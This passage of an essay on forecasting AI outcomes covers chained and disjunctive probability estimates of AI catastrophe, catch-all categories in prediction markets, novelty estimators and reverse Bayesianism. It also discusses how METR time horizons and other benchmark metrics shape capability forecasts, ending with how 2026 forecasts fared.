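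Not everyone accepted the first part of this. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post noted that, on Kaufman's figures, the freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, cryonics would probably have become big and successful, which would make nearly all the later failures less likely. Kaufman would have had to think this through for some 30 probabilities. Other readers objected to the name "multiple-stage fallacy" because it implies that listing stages is itself the mistake. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

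Carlsmith replied to Soares that some outcomes do need many things to go one way, such as being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. A good breakdown has one step for each separate requirement of the outcome. If something affects several steps at once, it should be a step itself. In the invented example, the forecaster would first ask whether the world is careless, then estimate the chance of catastrophe in each kind of world. Carlsmith thought that a few of his own premises might share a cause, such as very fast AI progress, but that the difficulty of making AI safe had little to do with how soon AI arrives.

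In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he also argued that a direct estimate can hide how many things have to happen for an outcome to occur. Another participant, who forecasts geopolitics, said that people in that field tend to overestimate the chance that a suggestive event, such as a border clash, will lead to something dramatic, such as a war. Going through the steps usually lowers their estimates, and this forecaster thinks it should.

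Carlsmith's appendix includes a shorter version of the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, well below 12.5%. But Carlsmith deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the two versions, so their agreement is a weaker answer to Soares than it would be if the versions were independent.

Soares's figures are more informative. He gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then filled in the six-premise version off the cuff and got 69%. He had predicted the drop, and he took it as a sign that he was making the mistake himself. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer who raised the objection, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall probability at 65%. Both men already believed in the effect, so these aren't blind tests.

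Doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's total by about a tenth, but his total on the three-premise version was about 15 times Carlsmith's. If that drop is typical, the number of steps can't explain much of the disagreement. Most of the gap between their totals comes from the second and third premises, which Soares put at 95% each and Carlsmith put at 35% and 20%. They disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people would respond well to a smaller disaster. Carlsmith expected most disputes about his number to come from disagreements like these.

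### Adding up paths

A list of paths can mislead in the opposite direction, because many small probabilities can combine into a large one. If three independent paths to a catastrophe each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With ten such paths, it is 40%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post, points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each path can inflate the total. People may write 5% for a path because it sounds small. If the right figure for each of the ten paths is 1%, the total should be just under 10% instead of 40%. The post adds that people rarely do the calculation. They just call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning it could happen in many ways, and let the listener imagine a high total.

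Paths can also overlap. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to a catastrophe that involves a war over AI and 5% to one that involves AI escaping human control. If a catastrophe involving both has a 2% chance, the total is 8%. Adding the two figures gives 10% because it counts the shared 2% twice. If we know only that ten paths have a 5% chance each, the total could be anywhere from 5%, if they all happen together or not at all, to 50%, if no two can happen together. The 40% figure depends on the paths being independent.

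Common causes matter for both methods. In a careless world, many things go wrong at once. Forecasters who ignore this will tend to underestimate the probability that every step in a long chain happens, and overestimate the probability that at least one path on a list does.

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to define the paths so that each outcome falls under exactly one. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* divides all existential catastrophes driven by AGI in this way and arrives at a total probability of about 12%. Half of this comes from humanity losing control of AI, and the other half from everything else, such as AI making other threats to humanity worse.

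The same choice arises when the outcome is survival. Carlsmith restated his argument positively, as six ways in which things could turn out fine, and got about 95%. Soares replied that this was no check, because giving each of six separate ways to be safe a probability near 50% yields about 98%. He suggested instead a chain in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Middling probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these steps give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found this helpful but rightly doubted that survival requires all three, since a competent field might, for example, manage with less time. The example still shows that the same cautious style of answering can give a 5% or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, depending on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires every step.

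### Whether splitting improves accuracy

Most of the evidence for splitting comes from estimates of quantities. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two earlier studies in which people estimated quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in 1970. Breaking the estimate into factors and multiplying them improved accuracy on nine problems in which the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but didn't help on six others. Its new experiments, with 280 people and ten problems, also showed a benefit for extreme and uncertain quantities. A later review, *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2015), lists 17 comparisons on decomposition. The nine that measured error reduction found an average of 35%.

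An AI catastrophe is uncertain, but these results may not apply to a chain of probabilities. Multiplying works well when the errors cancel. If three of six factors are 10% too high and three are 10% too low, the product is only 3% too low, but if all six are 10% too low, it is 47% too low. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. Forecasters who lean towards one half will make such errors whenever the correct probabilities are all above one half or all below it.

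In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher had graduate business students estimate probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by combining probabilities conditional on a related event. The combined estimates were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attributed this to random errors shrinking when the conditional probabilities are combined.

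This is a different kind of splitting from Carlsmith's. With a related event B, the formula is

P(A) = P(B) × P(A, given B) + P(not B) × P(A, given not B)

The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between the two conditional probabilities, and adding more related events doesn't drive it towards zero. The study supports asking how likely a catastrophe is if progress is fast and how likely it is if progress is slow. It provides little evidence about multiplying six steps together. When researchers have compared untrained people's direct forecasts of compound events with forecasts rebuilt from their marginal and conditional probabilities, the rebuilt forecasts were no better calibrated.

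*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a review which found that researchers had rarely compared split forecasts with those of a control group that forecast the whole outcome directly. In one exception, which involved extending a series of past data, estimating the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random part separately led to better forecasts. Forecasts about AI in 2070 lack that task's plentiful data and quick answers, so the main argument for splitting them into a chain of steps is that it reveals the forecaster's reasons.

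### Checking a split forecast

A forecaster can estimate the probability of the whole outcome before estimating the steps, then compare that estimate with the product of the steps. Good Judgment asked superforecasters in its survey whether the two differed, and in which direction. If they do, neither is automatically right, and it helps to work out what would reconcile them. Suppose someone agrees with Carlsmith's probability for each premise but feels that the total risk is 15%, not 5%. If they kept the last premise at 95% and raised the others in proportion, the first five would need to be about 81%, 99%, 50%, 81% and 50%. They may decide that 50% is right for the third and fifth premises. Or they may find that they can't defend near certainty about incentives, and lower the 15%.

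Another check is to change the number of steps. Carlsmith's last three premises could become one, "deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe". Someone who fills in both versions will tend to make them match, so an organisation that runs surveys should randomly assign people to the long or short version. If the overall probabilities differ by much more than chance would explain, the published forecast should include both. A separate check is to write a similar chain of steps for survival and see whether the probabilities of survival and catastrophe still add up to 100%.

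Finally, the forecaster should ask how the outcome could happen even if one of the steps failed. Carlsmith's examples include someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to, or deploying one by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for routes like these. He left out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. His 5% therefore covers only one kind of catastrophe, and quoting it as the chance of any AI catastrophe changes the event being forecast.

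## Leaving room for outcomes nobody has listed

Carlsmith could add a percentage point or two for routes outside his six premises because he had some of those routes in mind. A forecaster also has to allow for outcomes that nobody has thought of, using a catch-all such as "something else". The shortened fault trees suggest that people give this catch-all too little probability, but the right figure is hard to determine.

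### Why "something else" is hard to price

"Something else" describes no particular future, so a forecaster can't ask what would cause it or what signs would come first. This makes it hard to update the forecast on new evidence. Suppose someone gives this catch-all 5%, then reads news that had a 30% chance of appearing if one of the listed outcomes is coming. If nothing in the catch-all could have produced the news, its probability should fall to 0%. If everything in it would certainly have produced the news, its probability should rise to 15%, which is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3). The forecaster can't choose between these figures without some idea of what the catch-all contains.

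Omitting a category for unlisted outcomes is worse than including one, because ordinary Bayesian updating only moves probability among the outcomes already on the list. A forecaster who spreads 100% over four outcomes has nothing left for a fifth, however strong the evidence for it. Zabell (1992) asks what to do about "an outcome for which no slot has been provided", and distinguishes this from seeing an event that the forecaster had considered and given a probability of zero, because here the forecaster never suspected that the event existed.

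The meaning of the catch-all also depends on the rest of the list. If a forecaster gives "something else" 20% and then lists a new outcome with a 12% chance, "something else" should fall to 8%. A reader who compares only the 20% and the 8% might wrongly conclude that the forecaster now expects fewer surprises.

### Markets that add answers during trading

Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* is a prediction market about why AGI might turn out well. An outcome counts as "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the value of the best possible one and people alive today don't die or suffer any other awful fate. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote 15 possible reasons, such as worldwide coordination to delay AGI. The catch-all is "Something wonderful happens that isn't well-described by any option listed", followed by a warning that its meaning may change if other options are added.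 Anyone who bets on it therefore has to predict which options will be added, as well as what AI will do.

The boundary between the listed outcomes and the catch-all is unclear even if the list never changes, because people can disagree about how well an option describes an outcome. One commenter thought AGI might discover a new religion based loosely on the Golden Rule. He supposed the catch-all might cover this but felt it belonged in its own category. Another suggested a balance of power between people with AI and other AI systems, and a reader replied that option H already seemed to cover it.

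The probability of the catch-all answer, "something else", rose on Manifold from 8% when the market had 559 traders to 16% when it had 593. If the traders were coherent, a longer list of answers can't explain this rise, because a new answer can only take probability away from the catch-all. The traders may have changed their minds, or a few large bets may have moved the price.

Manifold also has a version of this market in which users submit the answers and can add new ones during trading. It had 349 traders, and its two leading answers were "We create a truth economy", at 15%, and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", at 14%. Krantz, a Manifold user, commented on the original market that his main reason for betting was to convey information to people with influence over research. When anyone can add answers, the list will partly reflect what people want to promote, and the prices may too.

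Manifold's code (*create-answer-cpmm.ts*) protects people who have bet on the catch-all answer, "Other", when someone adds a new answer. This applies to markets in which the answers' probabilities must add up to 100%, and such a market must have an "Other" before anyone can add an answer. Everyone who holds shares in "Other" gets the same number of shares in the new answer for free. Those who bet against "Other" get shares in all the earlier answers instead. A bet therefore keeps its original meaning, so a share in "Other" bought in January pays out if the winner wasn't on the list in January.

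Adding an answer disturbs the prices more than the payouts. Suppose "Other" is at 10%, and the money behind it in the site's trading pool equals the fee for adding an answer. The site's code first prices both "Other" and the new answer at 10%, which brings the total to 110%, then bets against every answer until the total is back to 100%. This lowers the earlier answers' probabilities, although nothing has made them less likely, and traders have to push them back up. The shift is smaller when there is more money behind "Other".

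Polymarket, another prediction site, takes a different approach and reserves places for outcomes that haven't been named yet. Its *Negative Risk Markets* describes lists that start with named outcomes, reserved places such as "Person A", and "Other". If a new candidate enters an election, the site gives that candidate one of the reserved places, and "Other" no longer covers them. Polymarket advises people not to trade "Other" directly.

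Under these rules, the same belief can imply very different prices for a share in "Other". Suppose there is a 20% chance that the winner of an election isn't on today's list, and that three quarters of such winners would be added before the market closes. A share in "Other" is then worth 20% of its payout under Manifold's rule and 5% under Polymarket's. Anyone using the price of "Other" as a forecast first has to find out what happens to those shares when a name is added to the list.

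### Estimating the chance of something new

A record of past surprises can help a forecaster to choose a number. Statisticians developed methods for this partly to help biologists, who wanted to know how likely the next animal they caught was to belong to a new species. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

P(next is new) ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

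This works because any observation in the record, had it come last, would have been a surprise only if no other observation was of the same kind. The share of observations that are the only one of their kind is therefore a reasonable guess at how often the next one will be new. The estimate is unreliable when there is little data. It gives 100% after a single observation, and 0% if every kind seen so far has turned up at least twice.

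Another approach imagines an urn, which Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, uses to explain several related rules. At the start, the urn holds only a black ball with weight θ. Drawing the black ball means that something new has happened, and we return it with a ball of a new colour. If we draw a coloured ball, something familiar has happened, and we return it with another ball of the same colour. Each draw adds a weight of 1, so after n draws

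P(next is new) = θ / (θ + n)

P(next is of kind j) = (number of times j has occurred) / (θ + n)

Ewens introduced this rule in 1972. Schipper identifies the case where θ is 1 with a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, probably the oldest explicit rule for predicting a novelty. A forecaster can choose θ by asking how likely the second observation is to differ in kind from the first. An answer of 50% gives a θ of 1, and 90% gives a θ of 9.

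With θ fixed at 1, the chance of something new after 200 observations is 1/201, or 0.5%. It makes no difference whether those observations were all of one kind or of 81 kinds, which seems wrong. A more general rule lets past surprises count. Each time we draw the black ball, it gains some weight, α, and the ball of the new colour gets only 1 − α. After n observations of k different kinds,

P(next is new) = (θ + αk) / (θ + n)

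If θ is 1 and α is 0.3, then after 200 observations the chance that the next one is of a new kind is 5% if 31 kinds have been seen so far and 13% if 81 have.

In all these urn models, the order of observations doesn't matter, so seeing a familiar kind and then a new one is as likely as seeing them in the reverse order. That may be reasonable for animals caught in the same forest in the same way, but it is much less reasonable for AI, because developers keep releasing systems that can do things earlier ones couldn't. Forecasts based on incidents with old systems may therefore underestimate the probability of new kinds of incident.

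The rules also assume that there will be a next observation. They can estimate how likely the next AI incident is to be of a new kind, but not how likely it is to happen or how much harm it will do. They are of no use for a catastrophe that has never happened, because with no past cases, Good–Turing would divide zero by zero and the urn model would give a 100% chance that the first catastrophe will be of a new kind.

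### How finely to sort the record

The estimate also depends on how a researcher sorts past events into types. Suppose a researcher sorts a record of 200 AI incidents twice, first into broad types and then into finer ones (all figures are invented). The last row uses the value of θ at which the urn's expected number of types equals the number the researcher found. This value is about 10 for the broad types and about 50 for the finer ones.

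| | Broad types | Finer types |
|---|---|---|
| Types seen so far | 31 | 81 |
| Types seen exactly once | 12 | 40 |
| Chance that the next incident is new, Good–Turing | 12/200 = 6% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Chance that the next incident is new, Ewens | 10/210 = 5% | 50/250 = 20% |

The 6% and the 20% don't contradict each other. The 20% chance of a new finer type includes the 6% chance of a new broad type, because any new broad type is also a new finer type. The remaining 14% is the chance that the next incident will be a new variety of a familiar broad type. The danger is that someone will publish "a 20% chance of something unprecedented" without explaining how different an incident has to be to count.

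A researcher could get almost any estimate by changing how detailed the types are. Descriptions so exact that no two incidents match would give 200 types seen once each and an estimate of 100%, while putting everything under "AI incident" would give 0%. As with other lists, the best level of detail probably depends on who will use the estimate. A company with a response plan for each of the 31 broad types would want to know how likely it is to need a plan it doesn't have, which is about 6%.

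The length of the forecast period also matters. With broad types and θ at 10, the next incident has only a 5% chance of being a new type, but the next 50 incidents have an 89% chance of including at least one new type. A catch-all in a forecast for the next decade may therefore need to be much larger than the figure for a single incident.

### What happens to the old probabilities

If a list has no catch-all, the probability given to a newly discovered outcome has to come from the other entries. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, known as reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old outcomes' probabilities the same.

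In the earlier case, a forecaster listed four outcomes for AI progress by 2030 and then thought of a worldwide halt to AI development. Suppose the forecaster considers the halt 10% likely, which is again an invented figure. Under the rule, the forecaster multiplies every old probability by 0.9. The forecaster has to choose the 10%, because the rule doesn't determine it.

| Outcome | Before | After, with the old ratios kept | After, with most of the halt taken from "accelerates" |
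|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | 30% | 27% | 22% |
| Continues | 40% | 36% | 38% |
| Slows | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Stalls | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Worldwide halt | | 10% | 10% |

The rule is closely connected to the urn models. If one type of incident has occurred 30 times and another 10 times, the first is three times as likely as the second to come next. A new type of incident doesn't change either count, so the ratio stays at three to one. Schipper proves that the Ewens rule and its more general version both satisfy reverse Bayesianism, although other beliefs in which the order of observations doesn't matter may not.

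The main objection to keeping the old ratios is that a discovery can be more relevant to some of the old outcomes than to others. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the Bayesian habit of changing beliefs as little as possible extends to new possibilities. In an abstract for a seminar at Stockholm University, Stefánsson wrote that keeping the old ratios is "not generally fitting" and that he and Steele defend a more restricted principle.

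The last column of the table shows how the objection might apply to AI. Governments would be more likely to halt AI development if it was moving fast than if it had already stalled. Some of the futures that the forecaster had counted under "accelerates" would therefore end in a halt, and most of the 10% should come from "accelerates". The ratio of "accelerates" to "stalls" then falls from 3 to 2.2.

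A defender of the rule could reply that the forecaster took two steps, first thinking of a halt and then applying what they know about governments. The rule might still be right for the first step. But it can give conflicting answers even without any extra knowledge. Suppose someone thinks that the first AGI will come from either an American laboratory (80%) or a Chinese one (20%), and knows of only one Chinese laboratory, called X. "X" and "a Chinese laboratory" both have a probability of 20%, a quarter of the American figure. The forecaster then realises that there could be a second Chinese laboratory, and gives it 10%. The two ratios can't both stay at a quarter, because "a Chinese laboratory" is now more likely than X. Keeping the ratio for X gives 72% to the American laboratory, 18% to X and 28% to the two Chinese laboratories together. Keeping the ratio for "a Chinese laboratory" leaves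 the American figure at 80% and cuts X to 10%.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process into two stages in response to counterexamples that Anna Mahtani published in 2021. The person first works out how the new possibility changes the set of possibilities, then extends their probabilities to it. In the example, the forecaster would first have to decide whether the original 20% was about X in particular or Chinese laboratories in general. This order seems right because the arithmetic is easy once that is settled.

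Supporters of reverse Bayesianism have also loosened it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the 2013 model so that a discovery can rule out something that had seemed possible. Schipper (2025) shows that a person with even a slight doubt about their original probabilities may appear to break the rule. Such a person considers several sets of probabilities and uses the one they trust most. They apply the rule to every set, but the discovery may change which one they trust most, and the ratios they publish will then jump. Few people fully trust their first set of numbers when forecasting AI, so the old ratios are little more than a sensible starting point.

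### When to include a catch-all, and how large to make it

A list of outcomes needs a catch-all such as "other" unless its entries cover every possibility by definition. "AGI by 2030" and "no AGI by 2030" leave nothing out, but a list of reasons why AGI turned out well could always miss one. Manifold's guidance for its older markets recommended a fixed list for question writers who think they already know all the possible outcomes. Few people who ask about the long-term effects of AI are in that position.

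The catch-all should also refer to a dated list, as in "none of the outcomes listed on 1 January 2027". Its meaning then stays fixed, much as Manifold's free shares preserve the meaning of a bet. If the organisers add an outcome in June, they can record it as part of January's catch-all. To see whether people have come to expect more surprises, the organisers can compare January's figure with June's total for the catch-all and every outcome split from it since January.

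Past lists are probably the best guide to the minimum probability of an unlisted outcome. Suppose an organisation has asked 40 similar questions, and 4 of them ended in an outcome that wasn't on the list. Laplace's rule gives (4 + 1) / (40 + 2), or about 12%, for the next one. If the new question covers a longer period than the old ones did, 12% is a minimum, because there is more time for something unexpected to happen.

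Without such a record, forecasters can estimate the total risk and the named risks separately, then compare them. A discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the gap as the probability of unnamed catastrophes. One participant warned against subtracting, because the world could suffer more than one catastrophe by 2100. Suppose the named risks are 5%, 5% and 4%, and the forecast for any catastrophe is 14%. Subtraction leaves nothing for unnamed catastrophes. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one named catastrophe is only 13.4%, so the chance of an unnamed one must be about 0.7%. If the total were 16%, it would be about 3%. This method can easily underestimate the unnamed risks, because people who estimate the total may also be thinking only of the risks they can name.

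Setting a minimum probability for the catch-all outcome, "something else", lowers a forecast's score only slightly if it turns out to be unnecessary. The logarithmic scoring rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a forecaster who gave that outcome 0% receives an infinite penalty. Raising the catch-all from 1% to 5%, and shrinking everything else in proportion, improves the expected score whenever the true chance of "something else" is above about 2.5%. Someone who is unsure whether the true chance is 1% or 10% should therefore prefer 5% to 1%, unless they are fairly confident that it is 1%.

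Sometimes a forecaster can't defend any single figure, because there is no record to draw on and reasonable methods give very different answers. They can then publish bounds instead of a full distribution. Suppose they can defend a 6% chance for the listed ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, and an 80% chance for the listed futures without one. They could report that the probability of catastrophe is between 6% and 20%, and leave the other 14% unassigned. People's lower and upper probabilities also change with the options they see, so the range still depends on the list, but it shows how much of the forecast depends on outcomes nobody has described.

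Caprio and Mukherjee (2021), in *Extended Probabilities and Their Application to Statistical Inference*, assign negative probabilities to outcomes that aren't yet on the working list, to show that nobody can bet on them. The probabilities become positive as the outcomes join the list, and their absolute values always add up to 1. One of their examples is the number of birds that live in a region. The answer must be a whole number, so the full set of possible answers is known before the working list includes them all. Nobody has a comparable set for the effects of AI, so a forecaster who used this method would still have to decide how much weight to give outcomes they can't describe.

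Bounds are often enough for a decision. A government that would require AI developers to hold insurance if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 5% can act on the lower bound of 6%. If its threshold were 10%, the bounds wouldn't be enough, and the forecaster should say so instead of choosing a probability for "something else" that puts the total on one side of the threshold.

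## Test suites with a fixed list of tasks, and outcomes without one

A forecaster who predicts a score on a fixed set of tests doesn't need a catch-all category, because every possible score is known before anyone runs the tests. Such forecasts are easy to check for coherence, and they usually resolve within months. Several have still been badly wrong, mostly because AI improved faster than the forecasters expected. People rarely care about the score itself. They want to know what it implies about AI at work, where the possible outcomes can't all be listed in advance.

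### What a suite settles in advance

A finite evaluation suite fixes the tasks, the possible marks for each task, and the rule for combining the marks. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the score is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x is the mark for a task, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The expected score must therefore equal the weighted average of the probabilities of passing each task. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 90%, 70%, 40% and 20% chance of passing four equally weighted tasks. The expected score is 55%, and a forecaster who expects 75% overall has to change something. This holds even if the tasks are so alike that a model tends to pass or fail them together.

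A suite also makes a question simple to resolve, as long as someone runs the tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testing a model means making six attempts at every task and then checking for cheating, and that the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks. METR doesn't test every model, and its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a time horizon. A question about the longest horizon that METR has published by December 31 will have a definite answer, but that horizon may belong to the second-best model if METR hasn't tested the best one.

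### Whom a different mix of tasks would help

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated its results for existing models. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11% (METR, 2026). The models hadn't changed, but the new mix of tasks favoured recent models over old ones, and GPT-5 over Opus 4.5.

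The change in tasks also made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the estimated growth over a year from about tenfold to 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Suites that cover several fields also need to weight each field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a suite of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect the best AI to matter most, left out government and real estate, and criticise suites that choose fields by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite doing badly at software engineering, so giving software more weight would presumably help its rivals. Anyone forecasting which model will lead therefore needs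 to know how the fields are weighted.

The biggest difference may be between tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that need judgment. METR added more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update's results.

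More tasks like these would lower the scores of all current models. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. A test suite that a computer can mark therefore favours the kind of work on which this training succeeds. This matters to someone using the score to predict how AI will do at work in general, though not to someone comparing two coding tools.

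### All-or-nothing marking and sudden abilities

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 20. The table shows this chance for tasks of different lengths.

| Accuracy per step | Passes a 5-step task | Passes a 20-step task | Passes a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
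| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

As accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the score on 20-step tasks rises from 12% to 82%. A suite that gave marks for each correct step would show an increase of only 9 points. On 100-step tasks, the score would stay near zero until the model was already very accurate, then rise suddenly.

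Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. That year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. On arithmetic problems, for example, the jump mostly disappeared when they gave credit for nearly correct answers.

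*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found thresholds on some tasks even with continuous metrics. Models performed at chance until they reached a certain level of skill at predicting text, and then improved. So a forecaster can't assume that a smoother metric will always give early warning, though it is worth looking for one.

A jump produced by the metric can also be real for the person using the model. An employer who can only use finished work gets very little from a model that completes 12% of jobs and a lot from one that completes 82%. A smoother metric is more useful for predicting that change, but the all-or-nothing metric better describes how it will affect the employer.

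### Fifty percent or eighty percent

METR's time horizon depends on a threshold too. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. We can write it as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%, which is h divided by 4 to the power 1/b. The two horizons are therefore two readings from one curve, and they don't provide independent evidence.

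METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, according to a forum post (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The first is about 5.5 times the second, or nearly two and a half doublings. A milestone defined at 80% success will therefore arrive about ten months later than the same milestone at 50% if horizons double every four months, and about 17 months later if they double every seven.

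The threshold can also change which model leads. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest horizon at 50% success: 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80% success, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record at 20 minutes, so Grok 4's horizon must have been shorter.

Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Users who need near-perfect reliability, such as hospitals, can't safely use the curve to estimate how long a task GPT-5 can handle.

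A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and got mixed results on the rest. If the model had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every task, a user who let it try three times and could recognise a correct answer would succeed 87.5% of the time. With the pattern METR found, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed tasks, the user would succeed 62.5% of the time, and more attempts could never raise that above two thirds.

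### What one point is worth

The amount of progress needed to double an AI model's time horizon depends on where the model starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of 2025, at 20 to 25 minutes, were in the range where difficulty barely rose with task length, so a small improvement could change them greatly.

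The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that including people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A forecast of how fast the horizon grows is therefore less sensitive to these errors than a forecast of when it reaches eight hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves that date by about five months.

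The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, merges many tests into one scale and doesn't rely on how long tasks take people. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 160 isn't twice as good as 80, and differences between scores are more useful than ratios. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the index at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year, so a 5-point lead equalled about four months of progress. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points. If that is wrong, a linear trend on this scale won't stay linear.

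The spacing of the points has already affected an important forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a similar index within Anthropic. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), growth on the index rose from about 15 points a year to 29, 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, that ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

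The AI Futures Project's factor of 1.7 for the speed-up due to AI depends on the 1.9, since it comes from combining that figure with METR's guess of an 80% share, as 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1). With 1.1 instead of 1.9, the factor would be only 1.08, and with 2.9 it would be 2.5. Outsiders can't easily judge which of these three figures is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found informative.

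A dispute in late 2026 concerned a different scale, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model has a perplexity of 16 if it predicts each word as well, on average, as someone choosing evenly among 16 words. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested using perplexity to measure this. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

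That last objection seems strong, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became far more capable. The strictness of the limit would also depend on whether the companies set it in points or as a percentage. A fall from 16 to 15 and a fall from 4 to 3 are both one point, but the first is a 6% reduction and the second is 25%. An agreement to improve by at most one point a year would therefore allow larger percentage improvements as models got better.

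### How forecasts of test results turned out

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was only 18 minutes below the median expert's forecast for the whole year.

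Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts, including some he made as a member of LEAP's panel. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, also concluded, in less than two months, that a prediction about the 50% horizon had been an underestimate.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
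| 80% time horizon, median LEAP expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, Todd | 6 hours | On track in October 2026, according to Todd |
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
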